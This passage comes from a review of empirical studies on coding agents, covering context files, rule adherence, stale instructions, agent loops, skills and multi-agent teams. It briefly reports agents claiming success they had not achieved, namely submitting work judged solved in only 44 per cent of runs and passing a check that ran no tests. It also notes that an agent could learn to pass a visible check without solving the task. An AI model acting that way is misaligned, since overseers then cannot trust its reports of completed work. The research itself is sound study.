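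A baseline that was low by chance is a simpler explanation. The study compared seven sets of rules with the same 58 runs without rules, and counted seven improvements out of seven as significant (p = 0.008). That p-value is valid only if the comparisons are independent, but they share a baseline. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the no-rules condition three times for their next experiment, it averaged 60.3 per cent, which removes most of the advantage. In a later experiment on 35 of the tasks, the agent solved 65.7 per cent with an 18-rule file and between 68.6 and 74.3 per cent without rules.

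The paper's best-known recommendation, to tell agents what not to do instead of what to do, is reasonable to try but has only weak support. The researchers removed one rule at a time from the 18-rule file. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered success by 20 points (p = 0.016), but one such result among 18 tests is not very surprising. The three rules that seemed to help were all prohibitions and the four that seemed to hurt were all positive instructions, while the other 11 made little difference. A test of this pattern that doesn't depend on the cutoffs for "helpful" and "harmful" gives a p-value of about 0.13. The benchmark also favors the refactoring rule, because small, targeted changes are usually enough to pass.

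### Which content has support

Overviews have the least support, at least in projects with decent documentation. Generic good-practice advice has little more. A maintainer of koog, one of the Kotlin projects, reviewed the project's two tuned files and found that much of the SkillOpt file was general advice that "the agent should know by itself".

Adding more kinds of content to context files did not reliably improve agents' code either, according to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026). In the study, agents described five small Python libraries in context files, then rebuilt each library from its file alone. The files covered all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, and the most useful kind differed between the two models tested. Even with detailed files, the libraries GPT-5.4 rebuilt passed all the original tests only 13 per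 cent of the time, and those rebuilt by Google's Gemma 4 never did. Rebuilding a library from a description is an unusual task, so these results are weak evidence about everyday coding changes.

When Gloaguen and colleagues removed instructions about testing from agent-drafted context files, the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.2 fell by 21 per cent on CTXBENCH and 16 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. A team might still want to keep the instructions, because the extra testing could catch mistakes that the benchmarks' checks miss.

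The most promising content for a context file is a fact that the agent can't work out from the project. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), practitioners report that design reasons, historical constraints and conventions often exist only in developers' heads. None of the controlled studies above directly tests whether including such facts helps, and Khatri lists the question as open. A fair test would use tasks whose solution depends on an unrecorded fact and compare a file that states it with an equally long file that doesn't.

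Two results come close to showing that context files help agents finish tasks. The context file for opshin warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its running time fell by about 23 per cent. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, on five tasks, and the file did not raise the success rate. An agent could also learn that the tests are slow by running them once, so the warning mostly saved it from having to discover this itself.

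The other result comes from koog. Its maintainer called one item in the SkillOpt file "great and important". It says that adding a new module means changing three files, which nobody had written down before. The maintainer also valued the GEPA file's rules about which parts of the code may depend on which. On two open issues, Claude Code took 15 and 20 minutes without a file and 6 to 8 minutes with either tuned file, and it cost less with them. The maintainer judged the solutions broadly similar. The time savings are only encouraging, because they come from one run per condition on two issues.

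For now, a sensible context file is short and covers unusual constraints, slow or non-standard commands, and procedures documented nowhere else. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but such a file takes little effort to write and leaves out most of the content that studies have found unhelpful.

### Beyond Python bug fixes

Most of these experiments used Python projects and tasks with a clear description and an automatic test. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models are trained on a lot of Python and may already be able to use its tools, which leaves less for a context file to add. Results could differ for a rare language or a company's private build system. The Kotlin study begins to test this, but it was too small to settle the question.

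CTXBENCH's precise task descriptions may also have reduced the measured benefit of context files. When the ETH researchers rewrote SWE-bench problems in the same style, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent. Real requests are often vaguer, so a context file might supply more missing information. But in the same test, agent-drafted files did not clearly help with the original SWE-bench descriptions either. With the files, GPT-5.2 did about 2 percentage points worse and Qwen3-30B-Coder about 2 points better.

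Automated tests also miss much of what developers want from these files. An agent can pass every test even if it uses the wrong package manager, ignores the team's naming rules or edits a generated file by hand. A context file that prevented these mistakes might leave the success rate unchanged and still be worth having.

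## Do agents follow the rules in context files?

A context file can prevent such mistakes only if the agent obeys it, and the evidence on whether agents do looks contradictory. In controlled experiments, agents follow a written rule almost every time. But researchers who checked agents' work in real projects found no sign that agents had ever followed more than a third of the testable rules.

### One rule and one short task

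Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested what agents do when a written rule conflicts with the code around it. They built a small web service with six endpoints (addresses at which it answers requests) and asked agents to add a seventh. In one case, all six endpoints returned a task's ID as a number, but the rule required a string and explicitly took precedence over the existing code. In another, the rule and the code differed on whether to wrap the whole reply in an outer field. The hidden tests accepted either form, so only the rule gave the agent a reason to depart from the existing code.

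Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol did each task 15 times under each condition. Without guidance, none of the 60 runs used the requested form. With the written rule in the task description, 59 used it and passed the tests. With only a code example, 38 did. Codex copied the example in all 30 of its runs, but Claude Code did so in only 8 of its 30.

In a further test, Zhu and colleagues moved the rule to the context file, where it worked in all 60 runs, as it had in the task description. They then tried a rule in the context files of four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. Agents followed the rule and produced working code in 117 of 120 runs. In another 120 runs without the rule, they never did both.

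The runs without guidance show that the rule caused the change. But this rule was about as easy to follow as a rule can be, because it was the only one that mattered, it applied directly to a short task, and in the main test its wording specified its priority. Real context files often contain dozens of rules, many irrelevant to the task.

*Harness-IF* comes closer to those conditions. Agents received 25 to 35 rules at once and worked through several requests. The 12 models followed between 72.1 and 85.9 per cent of the rules that applied. Each model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour. The exact percentages are unreliable because a language model helped decide most of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1 per cent of a small sample. The gap for rules against a model's usual behaviour is more trustworthy because it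 also appeared, at about 13 points, among the rules that a program checked.

### What agents did in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for evidence of adherence in 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) from 268 public projects. The commits came from GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The measurement had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 621 versions of the projects' context files and matched each commit to the version in force at the time.
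2. A small language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions and kept 6,552 that were explicit, asked for a concrete action and would leave evidence in the project. An instruction to run a style checker did not qualify, because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
3. For each instruction, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one that obeyed the instruction and one that didn't. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
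4. They ran each script on the commits that touched a relevant type of file. About half the instructions had no such commit, which left 2,053.
5. For each of these, they calculated the share of commits that complied.

On average, agents appeared to follow an instruction in 59.8 per cent of the commits checked. They appeared to follow 54.4 per cent of the instructions in every commit, 37.3 per cent in none, and the other 8.3 per cent in some.

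This split arises partly because many instructions had few relevant commits. The median was three, and 540 instructions had just one, so they could only score 0 or 100 per cent. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five commits, 86.2 per cent were still at one extreme or the other.

Having more commits doesn't help if the script that checks them is wrong. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 of them, or 71.3 per cent, checked the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with that mistake can repeatedly reject commits that follow the instruction, making it look as if the agent never follows it. Errors this common could account for a good part of the 37.3 per cent.

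Other errors can make agents look more obedient. The scripts examined whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so an agent could get credit for code that already complied, or blame for old violations. When Voria and colleagues tried the accepted scripts on a commit with no relevant files, 62.3 per cent reported compliance. The others presumably reported a violation. Irrelevant commits could therefore lower the measured rate as well as raise it, although the researchers argue that they can only raise it. The true rate could be higher or lower than 59.8 per cent.

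The study also didn't test agents without the rules, so they may have done some of what the rules required anyway. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) compares agents with and without a consolidated list of project policies. In runs that produced working code, agents without the list broke an average of 7.7 of the roughly 22.6 policies that applied, and agents with it broke 6.6. Most of their compliance did not depend on the list, although they may have found some of the policies in the project's own files.

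### Requests to add logging

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents handle logging code, which records what a program is doing so that developers can find out later why it failed. The study covered 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by agents, and reports that agents failed to comply with explicit logging requests 67 per cent of the time.

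That figure comes from only 15 pull requests, and in 10 of them the agent did not do what it was asked. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 42 to 85 per cent. These cases show that agents can miss a direct request in real work, even a detailed one. Agents complied with 3 of the 11 requests that gave specifics and 2 of the 4 vague ones. But the requests were in task descriptions, not context files, so the cases don't show that agents ignore context files.

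Agents appeared to do even worse with context files, meeting only 3 of 36 requests to add logging. Ouatiti and colleagues looked for any context file in the project, including ones the agent may not have received. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, notes that Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md by default. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that some projects keep their rules about AI contributions on a website or in a separate repository, where the agent can't reach them. A general request to log errors may also have been irrelevant to some of the 36 changes.

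Agents met all ten requests to remove debugging output before finishing, but the requests all came from one project, and the agents may never have added any such output.

### When obedience does harm

Following a rule is useful only if the rule is still right. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that an automated check by Treude and Baltes flagged context files in 23 per cent of 356 public projects for referring to code that no longer exists.

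Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, one file had an instruction to report messages with Python's print command, but the code now used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions. Half of the 320 runs included an extra sentence in the user's personal context file, which applies to every project.

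Without that sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1 per cent) followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two final replies, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each conflict. With this instruction, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. No agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

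Zhu and colleagues had given agents almost the same conflict, but they counted following the written rule as a success, while Xu and Wu counted it as a failure. An agent may be unable to tell whether the file describes an old convention or a new one that the team wants to introduce. Xu and Wu's sentence tells the agent to follow the code, which would be a mistake if the team has written down a new convention but not yet converted its old code. They tested only projects with an outdated file, so they did not measure this harm. Asking the agent only to report conflicts would avoid it, and that half of the sentence is worth testing separately.

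Xu and Wu think agents follow the file rather than the code because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Models learn to give tool output less authority as a protection against prompt injection. The effect of the extra sentence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would present the same rule once as an instruction and once as tool output.

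Outdated rules about conventions can lead to worse code. An outdated file path is more likely to waste the agent's time, because the agent has to find another path. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three lines with outdated paths from real projects. They planted 22 bugs and had Claude Code, running Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fix them with the outdated line, a corrected line and no line. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

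| Line in the context file | Outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the success rate would not have revealed that the outdated test command pointed to a missing folder and ran no tests. Agents had shortened its output by passing it through a second command, which made the shell report success. Sonnet's first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command. It then found the right tests, but it averaged 7.8 tool calls, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. This difference is tentative because it is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Deleting the outdated command did not save calls, because Sonnet then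 had to work out how to run the tests.

No agent corrected the context file in any of the 732 runs. Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path mentioned the problem in the final reply, and none suggested correcting the line. The agents' task was to fix a bug, and many developers would not want unrequested edits to a shared file. But if the line isn't corrected, the next session starts with the same error. Asking for a report may be enough to prevent this, since both agents in Xu and Wu's experiment reported conflicts in every run where the prompt included the extra sentence asking them to.

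### What could explain the gap

An agent is more likely to use an instruction when the task gives it a reason to. Mehtiyev and colleagues' results support this, although the three lines came from different projects and involved different tasks. The project with the outdated steps for adding a component offers a closer comparison. Agents there used the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report named only the general area of the problem, but in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. The bugs also differed, so the detail in the report may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests why rates in real projects could be low, since Voria and colleagues counted every commit with the right type of file as a chance to follow the rule.

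Vague wording probably explains little of the low adherence that Voria and colleagues found, because they tried to exclude vague instructions. Zhu and colleagues showed that stating a rule can work much better than giving an example. But none of these studies compared a vague and a clear version of the same rule.

The evidence on competing instructions is mixed. McMillan told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which the agent never added without the rule. In some of the 1,650 sessions, a second file prohibited comments inside functions, but this had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment. Xu and Wu's extra sentence, by contrast, reversed most of the agents' choices. Perhaps it worked because it specified which source should take priority, whereas McMillan's second file only contradicted the first, but nobody has compared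 the two approaches directly.

McMillan also tested common advice about the layout of context files. Adherence did not detectably change between files of 25 and 500 lines, or with the rule's position or the number of files. For length, a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect. This does not support the idea that an agent will overlook a rule just because the file is longer than the 200 lines Anthropic suggests. But the test measured only one very simple rule, and the result might not hold for a file with 50 demanding rules.

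The length of the work may matter more than the length of the file. In McMillan's sessions, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function it wrote. If the decline were steady, an agent that added the comment 95 per cent of the time at first would add it about 89 per cent of the time by the sixteenth function. The decline was uneven, however, and appeared in two of the three longer tasks, and McMillan had not planned the analysis that found it. The decline probably explains little of the gap, since the median commit in Voria and colleagues' data changed only one file. A small commit can still come at the end of a long session, though.

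The agents may also have improved. Voria and colleagues took their context files from a collection published in 2025, so many of the commits probably came from older models than those in the experiments.

Measurement error is the easiest explanation for researchers to check. They could take the instructions that agents apparently never followed, correct the scripts by hand and discard the irrelevant commits. A current agent could then redo the remaining changes with and without each instruction. If it followed most of the instructions, the low figure from real projects would be weak evidence of how agents behave now. If it still ignored them, studying those instructions would be the best way to learn why instructions fail.

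## Do recommended agent workflows work?

Some instructions tell an agent how to organise its work, for example to plan before editing or to keep going until the tests pass. Most recommended workflows make the agent use the model more, so a fair test compares them with an agent that has no such workflow but can use the model just as much.

### Plans, specifications and tests

A plan is supposed to expose a wrong approach before the agent has built anything on it. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geng and Neubig found agents working without supervision were more accurate with a design that combined plans, separate workspaces and test-based checks. The result doesn't show how much the plans contributed.

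*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan. The study used 41 tasks that each came with at least three skills, and varied only the instructions on how to combine the skills. One version gave the order in which to use them. Another gave the objective of each stage, and the fullest version specified which intermediate files each stage needed from earlier ones. For all three pairings of model and harness, both of the more detailed versions led to more successes than the order alone.

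Specifying the files added a further 3 to 12 percentage points on tasks with five or six skills. There were only 11 such tasks, and the gain amounts to one to four more successes in 33 runs. The agents were also given these instructions ready-made, so the benefit may not apply to plans that agents write themselves.

Writing a specification first should settle requirements that the agent would otherwise have to guess. The best support comes from a side result of the ETH Zurich study of context files, where precise task descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate much more than the context files did. But these tasks came from past changes to real projects, so a solution already existed. A developer who specifies new code may not yet know which details will matter.

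Tests written before the code give the agent a target it can check for itself. They are also less likely to repeat the code's mistakes, because the agent can't copy what the code does. The evidence on telling agents to test is mixed. Shepard and Albrecht's tuned context files raised a small model's success rate, but advice to reproduce a bug before fixing it was only one of many things in them. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed testing instructions from agent-drafted files, costs fell with no significant change in success.

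Neither experiment varied when the agent wrote its tests. A direct comparison would give two groups of agents the same budget and have one write tests before the code and the other write them afterwards. If the other group instead wrote no tests, a benefit of having tests could be mistaken for a benefit of writing them first.

### Fresh sessions

Starting a fresh session removes the failed attempts and outdated requirements that build up in a long conversation. There is good evidence that long conversations can cause problems. The models Laban and colleagues tested did worse when instructions arrived over several turns, and the agent McMillan tested followed a rule less often as a session went on.

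Laban and colleagues' comparison also gives some support to the remedy of starting a new session with all the requirements, which resembles their condition in which the model received everything at once. But their models had no project to explore. A coding agent that starts again loses what it learned from reading files and running tests unless someone writes it down, and it may spend much of the new session relearning it.

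Researchers could measure the net effect of restarting by interrupting sessions at a fixed point, continuing a random half and restarting the others with a written summary. Both groups should have the same remaining budget, and writing the summary should count against it. The best time to restart probably depends on the model and the length of the task, so advice to restart "often" is too vague to test.

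The programmer Geoffrey Huntley took this advice to its extreme in July 2025 with a technique called "Ralph Wiggum". A one-line script runs the agent on a prompt file and restarts it with the same file each time it finishes. The agent begins every session with an empty conversation and finds its earlier progress in the project's files.

### Running agents in loops

Every agent works in a loop of tool calls. Lulla and colleagues use the term "loop engineering" for an outer layer of software that starts agents repeatedly, on a schedule or after an event such as a failed build. Each session needs a stop condition that a machine can check. A well-designed loop also saves its progress, limits spending, has something other than the coding agent verify the work, and defines when a person should step in.

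The term spread in June 2026. Peter Steinberger, one of the four programmers in the study of practitioners' blogs, told developers in a post to design loops that prompt their agents, and it had more than eight million views by mid-July. The blogs and guides that Lulla and colleagues reviewed largely agree on what a loop should contain, but several build on the same posts by the engineer Addy Osmani, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

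To measure adoption, the researchers searched 36,487 GitHub projects for files that start an agent automatically and for patterns that a loop might leave in the change history. They inspected the 256 projects that matched and confirmed that a loop had run in 217, or 0.59 per cent of the sample. Most of these loops responded to events, mainly by reviewing new pull requests. One commenter quoted in the paper would call that a workflow, not a loop, unless the outcome of one run feeds into the next.

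The true share is probably higher, because loops on a developer's own computer, including those started with Claude Code's /loop command, leave no trace on GitHub. However, a record of many runs doesn't prove that an agent did anything. One project had logged 6,290 runs of an automatic system for sorting bug reports, but the agent hadn't started in any of the runs the researchers checked.

Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence that loops help. A Stripe engineer said the company's system produced about 1,300 pull requests a week, and Osmani reported that Mozilla had used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. The researchers know of no published data behind either number. Even if both are right, they don't show how much a developer would have achieved by prompting the same agent by hand. Loops can also be expensive, and one that repaired failed builds reportedly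 used about eight million tokens in 48 hours.

The paper proposes a controlled experiment that had not yet been run. It would vary whether the agent has an explicit goal, whether it receives warnings from code-analysis tools, and whether a simulated developer or an automatic "yes" answers its questions. Every condition would have the same time and token limits. But the experiment would cover only single sessions, so it wouldn't show whether restarting an agent over days or weeks is worthwhile.

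An older result shows why comparisons need equal budgets. In March 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5 in an agent loop scored up to 95.1 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while GPT-4 without a loop scored 67.0 per cent. This is good evidence that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it can revise its work. But it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 needed the loop's feedback or would have done as well with the same number of independent attempts.

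### What the stop condition can do

Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and an automatic check accepts every correct solution and one in five wrong ones. If the agent makes independent attempts until one passes, it will need 1.7 attempts on average, and the accepted solution will be correct 83 per cent of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.6). The loop raises the success rate by 33 percentage points, although each attempt is still correct only half the time.

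The figure stays at 83 per cent however many attempts the budget allows, because the check is now the weak point. If the agent can see the check, it may also learn to pass it without solving the task. A test of whether feedback helps would compare an agent that reads the error messages with one that starts afresh after each failure, with the same check and budget for both.

A loop without an outside check relies on the agent to judge when it has finished, and that judgement can be poor. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs across four models. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

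### Skills chosen by people and skills written by models

Skills are supposed to supply a procedure that the model doesn't know or wouldn't think to use. The strongest evidence for them comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It collected 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering, along with relevant skills chosen by people who knew the work. It ran 18 model-harness pairings three times on each task, with and without the skills.

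The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and all 18 pairings improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 11.6 in software engineering. Skills probably add less in software engineering because models already contain more of the knowledge that common software tasks require.

With three of the pairings, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted the task.

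| Agent | Success without skills, per cent | Change with model-written skills, points | Change with human-curated skills, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Some of the model-written skills were confidently wrong. In other runs, the agent never found the skills it had written, or wrote skills instead of working on the task. So bad content doesn't explain all of the losses. The result also doesn't rule out that skills could help if a model writes them after learning from real attempts.

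A typical skill probably helps less than the 16.6-point average suggests. When building the task set, Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, which removed many of the cases where a skill does nothing. They also didn't compare the skills with control text of the same length. But the largest gains are too big for either problem to explain. On one task, the success rate rose from 1.9 to 94.4 per cent. The skills behind the ten largest gains typically contained working scripts, sensible default settings or exact file formats, which an agent can't easily guess.

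Short skills did better than long ones. Scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with compact skills and 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length skills, but by 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. Different tasks had different skills, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap. Shortening a skill and rerunning the same task would be a better test.

### Why public skills did so little

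A developer who installs a skill from a public marketplace should expect much less. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. For each skill, a model wrote ten tasks that were set in a real project and meant to require the skill. Four pairings of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without it. On average, the agents passed 76.6 per cent of the checks without the skills and 76.9 per cent with them.

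Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. Testing 98 useless skills at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce up to five significant results on average, so six is little more than chance would explain. The strongest evidence of a real benefit is for a skill about Viper, a library for managing settings. The skill raised the share of checks passed by 17.7 percentage points. It helped in all four pairings, because the agent was supposed to use Viper in these tasks and never added it in half the runs without the skill.

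The most harmful skill lowered the score by 17.0 points. Agents followed its templates even where the templates contradicted the task, and for instance put required files in the wrong place.

Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found little benefit while Li and colleagues found a lot. Apart from the Viper skill, most public skills for software may repeat what models already know. Each of Han and colleagues' tasks also listed detailed acceptance criteria, which may have supplied what the skill would have added. Their average also included skills that made no difference.

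Han et al. and Cheng et al. both conclude that a skill can help one agent and hurt another. This is plausible, but their main figures don't establish it. In Han et al.'s test, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in another that ran the same model. If the skills had no effect, roughly half would still appear to do this by chance.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine pairings of model and harness and found that, on 37 per cent of tasks, skills helped some pairings and hurt others. Luck could produce this pattern. If a useless skill is tested on a task that every pairing solves half the time, with three runs per condition, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it will seem to help at least one of the nine pairings and hurt at least one other. More repeats on the same tasks would separate real differences between pairings from luck.

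Real users also have many skills installed at once, and the agent has to pick the right one. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed to compare agents with no skill, a hand-picked skill and a skill chosen automatically from a library, with and without memory of earlier work. Its first version describes the test but gives no results.

### Skills built from a developer's own sessions

A skill might also save a developer from repeating the same corrections. Huang, Du and Lan tested this in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), using 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers. A program and a language model turned about 80 per cent of each developer's sessions into a skill that described how that person liked to work. The researchers then replayed the tasks from the remaining sessions, with a model playing the developer, and had Claude Opus 5.5 score the results out of 100. They repeated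 the process with five random splits of the sessions.

| Skill given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Average score | Replays in which the simulated developer asked for more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| Generic, built from all developers' sessions | 68.4 | 30.0% |

Another developer's skill worked as well as the developer's own, so the small gain did not come from personalisation. Only the generic skill did significantly better than no skill (p = 0.003), and leaving the target developer's sessions out of that skill made no difference. The p-value is probably too low, because the five splits reused the same sessions. The study had no neutral text as a control, so any sensible advice about working habits might have raised the score by two or three points.

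The main reason to personalise the skills was to reduce the need for follow-up requests, and none of them did. Personal skills looked useful for 12 tasks where the developer had at least six related past sessions, scoring about 10 points higher than no skill and 6 points higher than the generic skill. This result comes from a single split, so it is a reason to run a larger test with developers who do similar work repeatedly.

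### Opposite advice about several agents

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave opposite advice on dividing work among multiple agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, Cognition's argument is that multi-agent systems don't pass context effectively. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, explains that an agent given only a short description of its part of the job doesn't know what the others have decided, so it misreads the task.

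jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Cognition's Walden Yan, compares this to a game of telephone and uses a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird as an example. If one agent draws the scenery and another the bird, neither knows what style the other has chosen.

Anthropic recommended using several agents for research. In its system, a lead agent plans the search and sends subagents to follow different lines of inquiry at the same time, each in its own conversation. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which divides easily into separate searches. Simon Willison, previously a sceptic, wrote "OK, I'm sold on multi-agent LLM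 systems now" in the post *Anthropic* (2025), which quoted these results.

The 90.2 per cent gain combines any effect of teamwork with the effect of extra computing. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* says that such systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

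Extra agents may still be a good use of those tokens. A single conversation can hold only so much text, while subagents can together read far more and return only what matters. A test of this would compare the team with a single agent that had the same total token budget and could save notes and start fresh sessions.

The two companies were largely advising on different kinds of work. Agents can search for separate facts in parallel, but their changes to one program have to fit together. In April 2026, Cognition said that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. According to gu-log, a site that summarised the follow-up, only one agent makes changes and the others contribute reviews or advice. The follow-up therefore keeps much of the original objection.

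### Which tasks gain from several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task type and set-up. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts and tools the same. In one, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. The table shows how the teams' scores differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of its score.

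| Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with business software | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing bugs in real projects | −15% | −2% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

These differences are large in both directions. With a coordinator, the average score for financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Agents could search regulatory filings and other sources separately, while a single agent had to go through them in sequence and did not get far enough. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although one agent could do both almost instantly. It used up its budget on messages.

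The bug-fixing result is the most relevant to coding agents but also one of the least certain. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a loss of 2 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total steps for teams and single agents, which is fairer than most comparisons. But a single agent may stop well before its limit. By the study's measure, coordination added 58 to 515 per cent to the single agent's workload, depending on the kind of team, so some of the teams' gain in financial analysis could come from extra computing.

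The study also offers a rule of thumb that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the statistical effect behind this threshold disappears after a standard correction for related results. In 15 of 16 further cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of four teams would beat the single agent. However, each case had only 20 tasks, and using the best of four results gives the teams four chances to win by luck.

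### A test with customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their team of agents, one planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. All three ran on the same model as the single agent and shared a limit on output tokens based on the single agent's usage.

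The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 points lower on average (confidence interval 12 to 44 points). In the two cases where the 45 per cent rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team often failed because it ran out of budget or took no action. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database.

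Part of the loss may come from a flaw in this team's design. The agent that made the plans could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the changes it ordered were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it on the full test. They also used mostly small, cheap models. The study is good evidence against assuming that a team will help, but a better-designed team might do less badly.

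Yang and Shi review other studies with controlled budgets, which also tend to favour simpler set-ups. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same amount of reasoning and found that a single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared automatically designed teams with a single model that answers five times and takes the most common answer. The teams mostly did worse and cost up to ten times as much. Many of the apparent benefits of teamwork may therefore come from trying more than once.

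Adding an agent that only checks the work has somewhat better support. Kang and colleagues added a checker to an airline service agent, which raised the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. This fits Cognition's later practice of letting only one agent make changes while others review them. But the agent with a checker used more computing, and Kang and colleagues did not give the agent without one the same amount.

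## How often do controlled studies support the advice, and what do they miss?

Nobody appears to have measured how often advice about agents is right. That would require listing the tips in circulation and testing a random sample of them. Counting published tests is easier, but the share with positive results would depend heavily on which tips researchers chose to test.

The most-tested tips, such as "think step by step", expert roles and politeness, are famous and easy to add to a set of exam questions. Researchers also have a reason to start with claims they doubt, because a null result on a fashionable tip attracts notice, as the ETH Zurich study of context files did. They may never publish a null result on an obscure tip. But the review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) warns that both research and practitioners' writing may favour positive or novel findings. These biases skew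 the evidence in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is stronger.

A formula in Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird's *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016) helps to show how much the choice of tips matters. Let π be the share of tested tips that really work, α the chance that a test confirms a useless tip, and β the chance that it misses a useful one. The share of positive results that are false is then

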